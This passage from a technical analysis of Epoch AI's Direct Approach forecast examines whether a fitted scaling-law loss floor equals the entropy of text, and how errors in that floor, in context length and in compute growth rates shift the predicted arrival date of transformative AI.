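As in the earlier example, changing the floor can't make a fall of 0.32 or 2.20 nats match the published law's 0.85. The last two columns use each draw's compute exponent, with the amplitude and floor adjusted to match the published law's losses at 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. This imitates a joint draw, in which the parameters come from the same refit, and narrows the range of requirements from ten orders of magnitude to less than five.

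Much of the remaining range comes from Epoch AI's standard deviation of 0.05, which is two and a half times the refit's standard error for each exponent. If a forecaster starts from the refit and moves both exponents by one standard error, 0.02, without changing A and B, the requirement ranges from 10^27.3 to 10^30.4 FLOP. If the forecaster also adjusts the amplitude and floor to match the data, almost the same compute exponents give 10^28.2 to 10^29.4 FLOP, as in the earlier table of floors. Drawing the exponents separately from the other parameters therefore widens the range from 15-fold to about 1,400-fold.

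Epoch AI adjusts its distribution afterwards. It makes low compute requirements less likely because transformative AI hadn't appeared at around 10^25 FLOP, and it multiplies the distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. Neither step compares a simulated scaling law with measured losses, so the two steps may not rule out the law in the last row of the table.

Refitting the scaling law to resampled runs, as Besiroglu and colleagues did 4,000 times, is an easy way to get joint draws of its parameters. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) uses 1,500 such refits and plots the parameters against one another to show which ones vary together. A forecaster can put each complete set of parameters through the compute formula. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) instead calculates the uncertainty of a prediction from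 the parameters' covariance matrix and the slope of the fitted curve. This simpler method assumes that each parameter has a linear effect, which is a poor approximation for compute requirements that change by orders of magnitude.

Resampling covers only the uncertainty within one formula. To include uncertainty about which formula is right, a forecaster could repeat the resampling with several formulas and weight each by how well it predicts runs left out of the fit. A simpler check is to fix the floor at a series of values and refit the other parameters each time, as *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) does for models that process text and images. The paper describes the floor shared by its two architectures as a structural assumption, and doesn't claim that runs of limited size can determine its value.

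### What larger runs would add

Apart from measurement error, every measured loss is an upper limit on the floor, but this limit falls slowly as compute grows. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a compute-optimal model's loss is 0.14 nats above the floor at 10^24 FLOP and 0.06 nats above it at 10^26 FLOP. The margin at 10^26 FLOP would still be three times the 0.02-nat gap.

Large runs help more by making the bend easier to measure. If the three losses in the earlier example have independent errors of 0.01 nats each, the error in the estimated floor is about 0.07 nats. Replacing the runs at 10^20.5 and 10^22 FLOP with runs at 10^22.5 and 10^26 reduces that error to about 0.02 nats. An error of 0.01 nats either way in the middle run then makes less than an 8-fold difference to the compute required for a 0.02-nat gap, compared with 100-fold before. The extrapolation also shortens from 6.8 orders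 of magnitude to 2.8.

This assumes that the large runs use the same text, tokenizer and training method as the small ones, and that the curve keeps its form. Developers' largest models usually fail the first condition and lack the small companion runs needed for the extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) still uses released models, and extrapolates their losses with only 512 bytes of context to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best loss in the same setup was 0.638, from the open model Kimi-K2-Base, and the paper uses this as an upper limit in its sensitivity test. At 4.5 characters per token, the difference is about 0.14 nats per token, seven times the 0.02-nat gap.

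## Whether the fitted floor is the entropy of text

More and larger training runs would give a more precise value for the fitted floor E, the loss at which one kind of model levels off. But the Direct Approach needs the entropy rate H, because a judge gains evidence at a rate of L − H per token. E can replace H only if the two differ by no more than a fraction of the target gap, which is about 0.02 nats per token for one scientific paper.

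### The assumptions that make E equal H

Treating E as equal to H requires four assumptions. The power law must hold at every larger scale, because E is its limit at infinite scale. The model family must be able to represent the source of the text, and training must find that representation. The context window (the preceding text that the model can use) must include everything that helps predict the next token. The text must also be stationary and ergodic, because otherwise there is no single H to compare with E.

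Let L∞ be the loss that a training method would really approach with unlimited parameters and data. Then

E − H = (E − L∞) + (L∞ − H).

E − L∞ is fitting error and can be positive or negative. L∞ − H is the excess loss from structure in the text that the method can never learn, and it can't be negative.

When Barnett presented the Direct Approach in 2023, one reader objected that the irreducible loss has no necessary connection with the entropy of text. The reader argued that E is the limit for one architecture, training regime and dataset, and that changing any of them would change E. Barnett accepted this description but replied that E should correspond to the entropy if the model can represent a large enough range of functions, because entropy can itself be defined as the limit of ever more capable predictors. Barnett also conceded that real models probably wouldn't converge on the entropy,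 because of constraints such as the limited context window. Barnett's reply is a reason to expect L∞ to be near H for a flexible architecture, but not to expect the two to agree to within 0.02 nats.

Architecture may matter less than the objection implies. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved checkpoints to plot models' losses on one dataset against their losses on another. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design, hardly moved the resulting curve, whereas changing the training data moved it a lot. This doesn't show that the two architectures share a floor, because they could follow the same curve but stop improving at different points on it. The main models the team trained had only about 420 million parameters, too few to show where either architecture would stop improving.

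The training method can change a fitted limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared two ways of using more compute on a fixed dataset: enlarging one model, or combining several that differ only in their random seeds. Loss levelled off at a lower value for the combined models, even though the text was the same. Neither limit estimates E, because both include the loss due to limited data.

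A fitted floor can also be close to zero if the formula allows it. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. The Chinchilla law gave a floor of 0.2193, and a more flexible formula called Farseer gave 0.0000008. The paper defends the lower figure on the grounds that a sequence of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a training corpus. The next token in that corpus is therefore fully determined, and the measured entropy approaches zero as the context gets longer. But this argument applies to memorizing a finite corpus. A judge reads new text, in which an unfamiliar sequence can still continue in many ways, so H can be well above zero.

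### What a mismatch costs

Any real mismatch adds to the divergence that a judge can detect. For a compute-optimal model,

L − H = (E − H) + M·C^(−κ),

and more compute reduces only the last term. If the judge is to need k tokens, the total must equal s·c/k, so the compute required is

C = (M / [s·c/k − (E − H)])^(1/κ).

The table applies this to a true divergence of 0.02 nats, using the published Chinchilla constants. The last column assumes a slowdown factor of 53 and c = 1.76.

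| E − H (nats) | Reducible loss allowed (nats) | Compute required (FLOP) | Longest text with unlimited compute (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | no finite amount | 930 |
| 0.02 | none | no finite amount | 4,700 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | 10^34.7 | 6,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10^32.8 | 9,300 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 10^30.8 | no limit |
| −0.01 | 0.03 | 10^29.6 | – |
| −0.05 | 0.07 | 10^27.3 | – |

If E exceeds H by 0.1 nats, no amount of scaling along the curve produces a model that can write more than about a thousand tokens, or about a sixth of a paper, before a judge identifies it. An excess of 0.01 nats leaves the target reachable but halves the allowed reducible loss, which multiplies the required compute by about 90. For a text of 21,000 tokens, the median length in Epoch AI's distribution, an excess of 0.0045 nats would put the target out of reach.

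By Liu's calculation, GPT-4's reducible loss was about 0.14 nats. If the fitted floor E exceeds the entropy H by 0.1 nats, GPT-4's true divergence was 0.24 nats, and unlimited scaling would reduce it to 0.10. The text that the model could sustain would then become at most 2.4 times as long, whatever the slowdown factor s.

The limit on text length applies only if the training method's loss levels off at E. If fitting error has made E too high, larger runs will reach losses below it and the forecaster will have to refit the curve. A better architecture or a longer context window could also bring the loss below E, but the loss would then follow a different curve, and the old constants couldn't be used to calculate the compute required.

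If H exceeds E by 0.05 nats, a loss 0.02 above H is 0.07 above E, and the compute requirement falls by about 3.5 orders of magnitude. But the power law must then fail before it reaches its own limit, because its curve would meet H at about 10^28.2 FLOP and continue below it, which is impossible. Real losses would have to start flattening before that point. If they did so before 10^27.3 FLOP, the compute requirement would fall by less than the formula suggests.

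Separating E from H also removes the cancellation that made the Direct Approach insensitive to the floor. Once H has its own value, the target loss, H + s·c/k, is fixed, and raising E alone moves the loss curve away from it. The Chinchilla refit made Convergence Analysis's median arrival date earlier because the calculation in effect treated the higher floor as a better estimate of H. If other evidence had already fixed H at 1.69, the same refit would have made the target unreachable.

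### How the floor depends on context

More context can lower the entropy of the next token but cannot raise it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* therefore divides the floor into a resolvable part, which further information would remove, and a subjective part, which would remain. Adding parameters or training data changes neither. A model that sees only the last 2,000 tokens has a higher floor than one that sees 100,000, if the distant text is informative.

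In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) assume that H_n, the entropy of the next token given n previous ones, exceeds its limit H by an amount that shrinks as n^(−γ). They trained small transformers and estimated γ from how loss fell over the early part of the context, getting 0.325 for short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At γ = 0.265, halving the excess takes nearly 14 times as much context. These estimates come from short contexts, so the excess may shrink faster or slower in longer ones.

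The same theory links the scaling law for data to how much context a model can learn to use. Correlations between tokens n positions apart weaken as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)), and its loss approaches H as P^(−γ/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β from the text and predicted the data exponent without fitting it. The prediction closely matched the losses of GPT-2-style and Llama-style models.

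If that account also holds for large models, the power law must break when the usable distance reaches the end of the context window. Training runs that stop before that point would not show the break. The floor E fitted to those runs could then be too low, below any loss that a model with that window can reach.

Lengthening the context window can lower the floor but also increase the reducible loss, because a longer context gives a model more to learn. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, found that the losses of well-trained models approximately follow C₀ + C/l^γ, where l is the number of visible tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assumed the same form. But when Shi and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens, the lowest loss on new text came at an intermediate window length, and that length increased with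 the amount of training data.

For very long contexts, it is unclear whether entropy has a floor above zero at all. Scheibner and colleagues found no plateau for web pages or Wikipedia, though poetry seemed to reach one. They consider the lack of a plateau consistent with a 1990 conjecture by Hilberg, under which the entropy per character would eventually vanish, although the decline is much slower than shorter texts had suggested. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so it is unclear whether such trends hold in the limit or only for texts of finite length. The estimates are also noisy. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in the long-context part of Scheibner's data at about ±0.02 bits per character, or about ±0.07 nats per token, which is more than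 three times the target gap.

An entropy rate of zero would not make the Direct Approach's target unreachable, however, because a judge who reads one paper can't use text that came before it. The relevant quantity is the sum of L_n − H_n over the paper's 5,600 tokens, where L_n is the model's loss after n tokens. A context window that covers the whole paper is therefore long enough.

A shorter context window does increase the divergence. Suppose a model sees only the previous 2,048 tokens, and each doubling of context beyond that would lower the true entropy by 0.02 nats. Averaged over the whole paper, the missing context adds about 0.011 nats per token to the divergence. This multiplies the compute needed to reach a 0.02-nat target by more than 100. Developers can avoid the problem by using longer windows (Llama 3.2, which Scheibner and colleagues tested, has a 128,000-token window). But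 a scaling law fitted to models with short windows doesn't give the compute that models with long windows need.

### Independent estimates of the entropy

If even one model's average loss on new text from the same source is below E, then E overestimates H by at least the difference.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* contains an apparent example of released models scoring below a fitted floor. The floor, taken from an earlier extrapolation, is 0.4365 nats per byte for C4, a collection of web pages from 2019. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 0.430 and GLM-4.5-Base scored 0.417, which is about 0.09 nats per token below the floor. But the test pages had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and memorization could partly explain their low losses.

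For its main estimate, the paper uses web pages collected in August 2026, which are unlikely to be in most of the models' training data. The researchers fitted one shared floor to the losses of 28 sets of models from five families. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, and floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well. They lowered the top of the range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. At 4.5 bytes per token, the remaining range is 1.17 to 1.50 nats per token, more than 16 times as wide as the 0.02-nat gap.

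Losses were much higher in the same paper's short-context tests. Kimi-K2-Base scored 0.638 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context, compared with 0.491 on the recent web pages with up to 1,024 tokens. The difference is equivalent to 0.46 nats per token. The short-context tests mostly used educational web pages, so the type of text may explain part of the difference.

The table puts these estimates beside some older ones. It converts everything at 4.5 characters per token and treats a byte as a character.

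| Estimate | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing experiment, 1951 | 0.6–1.3 | 1.9–4.1 |
| Extrapolated compression (Grassberger, 2002) | 0.5–0.9 | 1.6–2.8 |
| Best compression of a Wikipedia file by January 2024 | 0.86 | 2.68 |
| Human prose, inferred without a language model, 2026 | 0.77 | 2.40 |
| Ensemble paper, 512 bytes of context: best measured loss | 0.638 | 1.99 |
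| Ensemble paper, 512 bytes of context: extrapolated floor | 0.593 | 1.85 |
| Ensemble paper, recent web pages: best measured loss | 0.481 | 1.50 |
| Ensemble paper, recent web pages: extrapolated floor | 0.458 | 1.43 |
| Chinchilla floor, refit | 0.58 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla floor, original | 0.54 | 1.69 |

The floor of 1.85 for short contexts is close to the refit's 1.82, but this doesn't confirm that either is the entropy of text. The 1.85 figure is an extrapolation, and a floor for 512-byte contexts should be higher than one for longer contexts. The best measured loss on recent web pages is below both Chinchilla floors, which is weak evidence that those floors are too high. But the text and tokenizers differ, so a proper test would be to run the same model on new text from the mixture that Chinchilla's developers used.

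Several of the estimates also assume, as the fitted floor E does, that a trend continues to its limit. Liu describes how Grassberger compressed English with larger and larger codebooks, reached 1.82 bits per character with 6,000 codes, and extended the trend to an infinite codebook to get 0.7 ± 0.2. The estimate of 0.77 in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* needs no trained model, but its method discards sequences that occur too rarely to give reliable statistics, so it can miss long-range structure that would lower the entropy.

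A model's confidence can't show how close its loss is to H either. Scheibner and colleagues compared each model's average loss with the average entropy of its predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. In three of the four models, the two agreed closely at long contexts. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* proves that they agree for any well-calibrated model, so the agreement doesn't show that the models are nearly perfect. For example, if a predictor ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, its loss equals its average entropy but is far above H.

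H is hard to bound from below because, as Liu explains, a computer can't in general establish that it has found the shortest program that generates a given text. Shannon did derive a lower bound from his guessing experiment. If p_k is the share of characters that a person gets right on the kth guess, his two bounds are

Σ k·(p_k − p_(k+1))·ln k ≤ H ≤ −Σ p_k·ln p_k.

The upper bound holds because anyone with an exact copy of the guesser could reconstruct the text from the number of guesses each character took. The lower bound holds only if the guesser always guesses the most likely characters first. In Liu's counterexample, a source alternates between two symbols, so its entropy is zero, but the guesser deliberately names the wrong symbol first. Every symbol then takes two guesses, and the formula gives a "lower bound" of 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. Even if both ends of Shannon's range of 0.6 to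 1.3 bits per character were valid bounds, the range would span about 2.2 nats per token, more than 100 times the gap that the forecast depends on.

### Why scientific papers have a different floor

Epoch AI's target is a scientific paper, but the Chinchilla floor was estimated mostly from web pages and books. A paper repeats technical terms and stock phrases, which makes it easier to predict, but it also contains measurements and names that the preceding text doesn't determine. Its entropy could therefore be higher or lower than a typical web page's.

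Even two samples of web pages can give considerably different losses. The recent pages in the ensemble paper were filtered with rules modelled on C4's, yet Qwen2.5-72B's loss was 0.395 nats per byte on them and 0.479 on C4. The difference is about 0.38 nats per token. Part of this gap may come from the choice of pages rather than from a change in how people write.

The assumption of ergodicity also fails here, because one long document doesn't represent a whole collection. For example, you can't estimate the statistics of physics papers from a poem, however long it is. Each kind of text has its own entropy rate, so a floor fitted to the mixture can at best estimate the average of those rates.

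Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, including web pages, computer code and Proof Pile 2 (scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code). They fitted a separate floor to each dataset and also estimated the floor that models trained on one dataset would reach on another. That floor was often substantially higher than the floor for models trained directly on the second dataset. Unlimited scaling on web pages would therefore not necessarily produce a model that writes papers as scientists do.

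Including papers in the training mixture removes most of that problem in principle. Suppose papers make up 1 per cent of the mixture. An ideal model of the whole mixture gives any paper at least 1 per cent of the probability that an ideal model of papers would give it, so its extra loss on the paper is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats in total. Over a 5,600-token paper, that is less than 0.001 nats per token. The extra loss is small because the early tokens identify the text as a paper, and the mixture model then predicts almost as a model of papers would.

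A real model's average loss can hide poor performance on papers. If papers are 1 per cent of the tokens, a divergence of 0.1 nats on papers adds only 0.001 nats to the average. A model could therefore be 0.02 nats above the average floor and still have five times the divergence on papers that the one-paper target allows. Another reader similarly asked Barnett in 2023 whether more data unrelated to science might keep lowering the overall loss without improving scientific ability.

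Reducible loss may also fall differently on papers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that for models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, the losses on two datasets follow

L₁ − E₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^p,

where the subscripts mark the datasets. Across all pairs, K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 and p from 0.88 to 1.13. The extreme values of K came from the pairing of Proof Pile 2 with the SmolLM Corpus. If the published Chinchilla law describes the first dataset, moving either K or p from 1 to one end of its range changes the compute needed for a 0.02-nat gap on the second by a factor of about 20 to 50. The change can go in either direction.

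Barnett acknowledged in 2023 that the Direct Approach needed scaling data from scientific text, which was not available. The relation between datasets offers a way to get some with little extra training, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues were able to transfer a scaling law to a new dataset with as few as eight additional models. The transferred law would describe scientific papers instead of web pages, but its gap would still be measured from E₁, a fitted floor that may not equal the entropy of those papers.

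## How orders of magnitude of compute become years

An error in the floor changes the compute requirement by some number of orders of magnitude. How many years that adds or removes depends on how fast effective compute is growing. (Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year, which is 2023 in Epoch AI's model.)

### The conversion

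Suppose the largest training run has C₀ of effective compute in year t₀, and this grows by g orders of magnitude a year. It reaches a requirement C in year

t = t₀ + (log10 C − log10 C₀)/g.

A different floor changes only log10 C, so

shift in years = shift in orders of magnitude / g.

The table applies this rule to some of the earlier results. At g = 1.3, effective compute grows 20-fold each year, and at g = 0.3 it doubles.

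| Change in the requirement | Shift at g = 1.3 | Shift at g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 orders (one standard error in the refitted Chinchilla floor) | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| 2 orders (the Chinchilla refit, for one paper) | 1.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 orders | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| 8 orders (a more general formula instead of the Chinchilla law) | 6.2 years | 27 years |

An error of three orders of magnitude therefore shifts the forecast by about two years when growth is fast and by a decade when it is slow. Growth slows mainly because spending can't keep rising at the same rate. A developer can triple its budget every year while a training run costs tens of millions of dollars, but not once a run takes a noticeable share of the world's economic output. After that, nearly all the growth has to come from better chips and algorithms.

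If growth slows partway, each order of magnitude has to be divided by the growth rate at that point. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude per year until it reaches 10^33 FLOP, and by 0.3 per year after that. Lowering a requirement of 10^33 FLOP by two orders of magnitude then brings the forecast date forward by 1.5 years, while raising it by two orders delays the date by 6.7 years.

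### Growth in Epoch's interactive model

Epoch AI runs its model many times, each time drawing a compute requirement T and a set of growth rates. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

A·I·F > T,

where I is the dollars spent on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A is the gain from better algorithms.

Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 146 to 246 per cent a year (80 per cent interval), or roughly threefold. Epoch AI caps it at a share of world output, between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 0.14 per cent, or about $165 billion. If S is the spending that the trend predicts and l is the cap, then

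I = l·(1 − e^(−S/l)).

While trend spending, S, is far below the cap, actual spending, I, almost equals S. When the trend reaches the cap, actual spending is 63 per cent of the cap and its growth is already slowing. With central values, the trend reaches the cap around 2030. Varying the cap across its full range moves that date by only two or three years either way, because the trend triples every year and so grows tenfold in about two years.

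Epoch AI calculates compute per dollar by multiplying the speed of a top chip by its working life and dividing by a price of $5,000. In 2023 this gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so $61 million buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also assumes that chips gain about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year from specialization for AI, up to 250-fold. (The appendix has "max" in this formula where a limit requires "min".) A chip's working life is three years if chips improve by 30 per cent a year and twelve if they stop improving, which partly offsets the effect of a stall on compute per dollar.

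Epoch AI bases its forecast of algorithmic progress on an estimate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It multiplies this by a factor for how well that progress transfers to potentially transformative models. The factor has a median of about 0.66 in the appendix, which lowers the rate to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. The total gain from algorithmic progress levels off at a limit whose median is about five orders of magnitude.

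The table adds up these central values, assuming that chips get 30 per cent faster each year.

| Orders of magnitude a year | Spending growing | Spending at its cap | Algorithms and specialization also at their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chip speed | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Specialization | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Algorithms | 0.27 | 0.27 | – |
| Total | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
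| Shift from a two-order error | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 17 years |

The last column describes the 2040s or later. When Convergence Analysis reran the notebook, a drop of two orders of magnitude in required compute moved the median from 2054 to 2044. This implies compute growth of about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, as expected so late in the forecast.

### Two adjustments that reduce the floor's effect

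Epoch AI makes two changes to its distribution before comparing T with available compute, and both reduce the effect of an error in the floor.

The first adjustment accounts for the absence of transformative AI when the largest runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI treats its arrival as a random event whose yearly rate rises with the 0.3 power of compute. One formula that fits its description is a rate of (C/T)^0.3 a year, where C is the compute of the largest run and T is the compute required, so the rate averages one arrival a year when C equals T. Epoch AI assumes that the world spent eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25 without an arrival. The probability of that history is 0.2 per cent if T is 10^23 FLOP, 22 per cent if it is 10^25, 68 per cent if it is 10^27 and 95 per cent if it is 10^30. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of T by the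 corresponding figure.

The update therefore removes most of the very low compute requirements and hardly changes the high ones. If a steeper scaling law pushes part of the distribution below 10^25 FLOP, the update heavily discounts that part, so the median falls less than the individual requirements do.

Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute required, the second adjustment moves every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP. It multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between them by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, and an error of two orders of magnitude shrinks to about 1.4. Epoch AI doesn't derive the 5/7, so this part of the reduction is based on judgement rather than evidence about scaling.

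Suppose the compute requirement has a lognormal distribution with a median of 10^35 FLOP and an 80 per cent interval from 10^26 to 10^44, roughly what Epoch's values for text length and the slowdown factor produce. If a new scaling law lowers every requirement by two orders of magnitude, the median falls by 1.4 orders after the update, and the 5/7 scaling reduces that fall to 1.0. At g = 0.3, the date moves about 3.4 years earlier, instead of the 6.7 years that the full two orders would give.

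A forecaster using the model today would also need to extend its history to the present. One more year at 10^26 effective FLOP without transformative AI would cut the relative weight of a 10^27 requirement from 68 to 41 per cent.

### The published dates

The median arrival date has moved earlier with successive versions of the model:

- Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, got 2036 as the average of five runs with Epoch's default inputs.
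- In May 2024, Convergence Analysis reported 2033, with a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and 79 per cent by 2100.
- Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with 57 per cent by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 91 per cent by 2100. The 80 per cent interval is 2025 to 2084.

In July 2023 Epoch AI introduced the upper-bound adjustment and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the estimate from computer vision. In October 2023 it raised its estimate of spending growth from 34–91 per cent a year to 146–246 per cent by using the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. Until January 2024 it also scaled the distribution so that the probability of transformative AI arriving by 2100 was 100 per cent.

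Epoch AI doesn't explain in its update log how the median became 2029. The change in spending growth is a plausible cause. At central values, it raises g from about 0.70 to 0.94, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP is met in 2030 instead of 2032. But Epoch AI made that change seven months before Convergence Analysis reported 2033, so it explains the difference only if Convergence Analysis had used an older version. The appendix still lists the old spending growth, with a mean of 62.7 per cent, so a model rebuilt from the appendix would not include the change.

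### Changing the other inputs

Convergence Analysis varied the slowdown factor s and the text length k in the interactive model, starting from the median of 2033. The third column of the table gives the change in the compute requirement, based on the compute formula after the 5/7 scaling. The last column divides that change by the delay.

| Change | Median date | Orders of magnitude added | Implied growth per year |
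|---|---|---|---|
| 80% interval for s from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2039 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| k ten times as large | 2057 | 4.7 | 0.19 |
| 80% interval for s of 2–5 | 2076 | 5.7 | 0.13 |

The implied growth rate falls as the date gets later, as expected when spending and algorithms approach their limits. The rates are approximate because the new intervals for s also change the spread of the distribution. Changing the intervals in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. It attributes this to updating on the fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

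For a gap target, these two inputs matter more than the statistical error in the floor. Moving s from the 15th to the 85th percentile of Epoch's distribution changes the compute requirement by 9.6 orders of magnitude before any adjustment. Moving the refitted Chinchilla floor from one standard error below its central value to one above changes the requirement by 1.2 orders. Only the choice of scaling formula has an effect comparable to that of s, at about eight orders.

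The growth inputs set how many years each order of magnitude of compute takes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions over four months. Hadshar put their forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's model and left the compute requirement unchanged.

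| | Epoch default at the time | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth per year | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Algorithmic progress (orders per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median arrival date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Spending growth contributed most to the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Current spending hardly mattered. Using the superforecasters' figure of $35 million instead of $60 million lowers the starting point once, by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, while a lower growth rate reduces effective compute further every year. With the superforecasters' inputs, the central estimate of growth in effective compute is about 0.34 orders of magnitude a year from the start, so an error of two orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by about six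 years, even in the near term.

The tournament's forecasters would not necessarily accept these dates. In a survey afterwards, the superforecasters gave transformative AI, defined as world economic growth above 15 per cent in a single year, a 3.75 per cent chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 16 per cent. Their spending forecasts now look too low. They expected spending to grow by 6.4 to 11 per cent a year, which would multiply the cost of the largest training run by only 5 to 15 between 2024 and 2050. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 90-fold in three years, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that total includes much more than one training run.

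### Growth rates in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year over the previous decade. Its newer figures measure the resources available for training, not the compute used in individual runs, and most show somewhat slower growth.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) found much slower progress in small experiments. They combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years,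 or 1.9-fold a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models, decade to 2024 | 4–5× | 0.60–0.70 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 0.60 |
| Capacity of the largest data center (doubles every 7 months) | 3.3× | 0.52 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 0.48 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Ho and colleagues | 6× | 0.78 |
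| Pretraining efficiency at small scale, Patel and Han | 1.9× | 0.27 |

Adding data-center growth to the estimate by Ho and colleagues gives 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. The pairs in the table range from 0.67 to 1.48, so at current rates an error of two orders of magnitude in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by 1.4 to 3 years.

Patel and Han warn that their result may not apply to large models. Small models benefit more from carefully filtered data, while many improvements in model design mainly make larger training runs possible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same issue with invented numbers, in which a design that saves 10 per cent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP might cut it by a factor of four at 10^25. Such a gain would change the slope of the loss curve as well as its position. With Davidson's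 numbers, the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 would become about 0.171, a change nearly as large as the refit's. Gains that grow with scale would also make algorithmic progress depend partly on growing compute, so both could slow when spending levels off.

The starting point is uncertain too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). With its central values, Epoch's model would have put the largest run of 2026 at almost 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Both figures can be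 right, because Kaplan's covers only most of the models and the others may have taken more. Kaplan's figure also includes the compute for later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, so pretraining alone took less.

The effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. After three years of progress at 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, the run is equivalent to 10^28.3 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. At 0.27 orders a year, it is equivalent to 10^26.8. Under the published Chinchilla law, getting within 0.02 nats of the entropy floor takes 10^30.8 FLOP. If physical compute grows by 0.52 orders a year and algorithms keep improving at the assumed rate, a developer starting from that run would get there in about two years in the first case and five in the second. An error in the starting point shifts the date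 by as much as an equal error in the requirement.

Any of these rates could change. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) allows for slower growth because of limits on chip production, investment and energy, and for faster growth as AI systems take over more of AI research. It also reports that Davidson's earlier model, which had predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. If automated research keeps g high, an error in the assumed floor will shift the forecast by fewer years than it would in Epoch's model after spending levels off.

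### Gains that pretraining loss does not measure

The Direct Approach uses a model's loss after pretraining, when the model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and following instructions. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage, so the model can become much more capable without any change in that loss.

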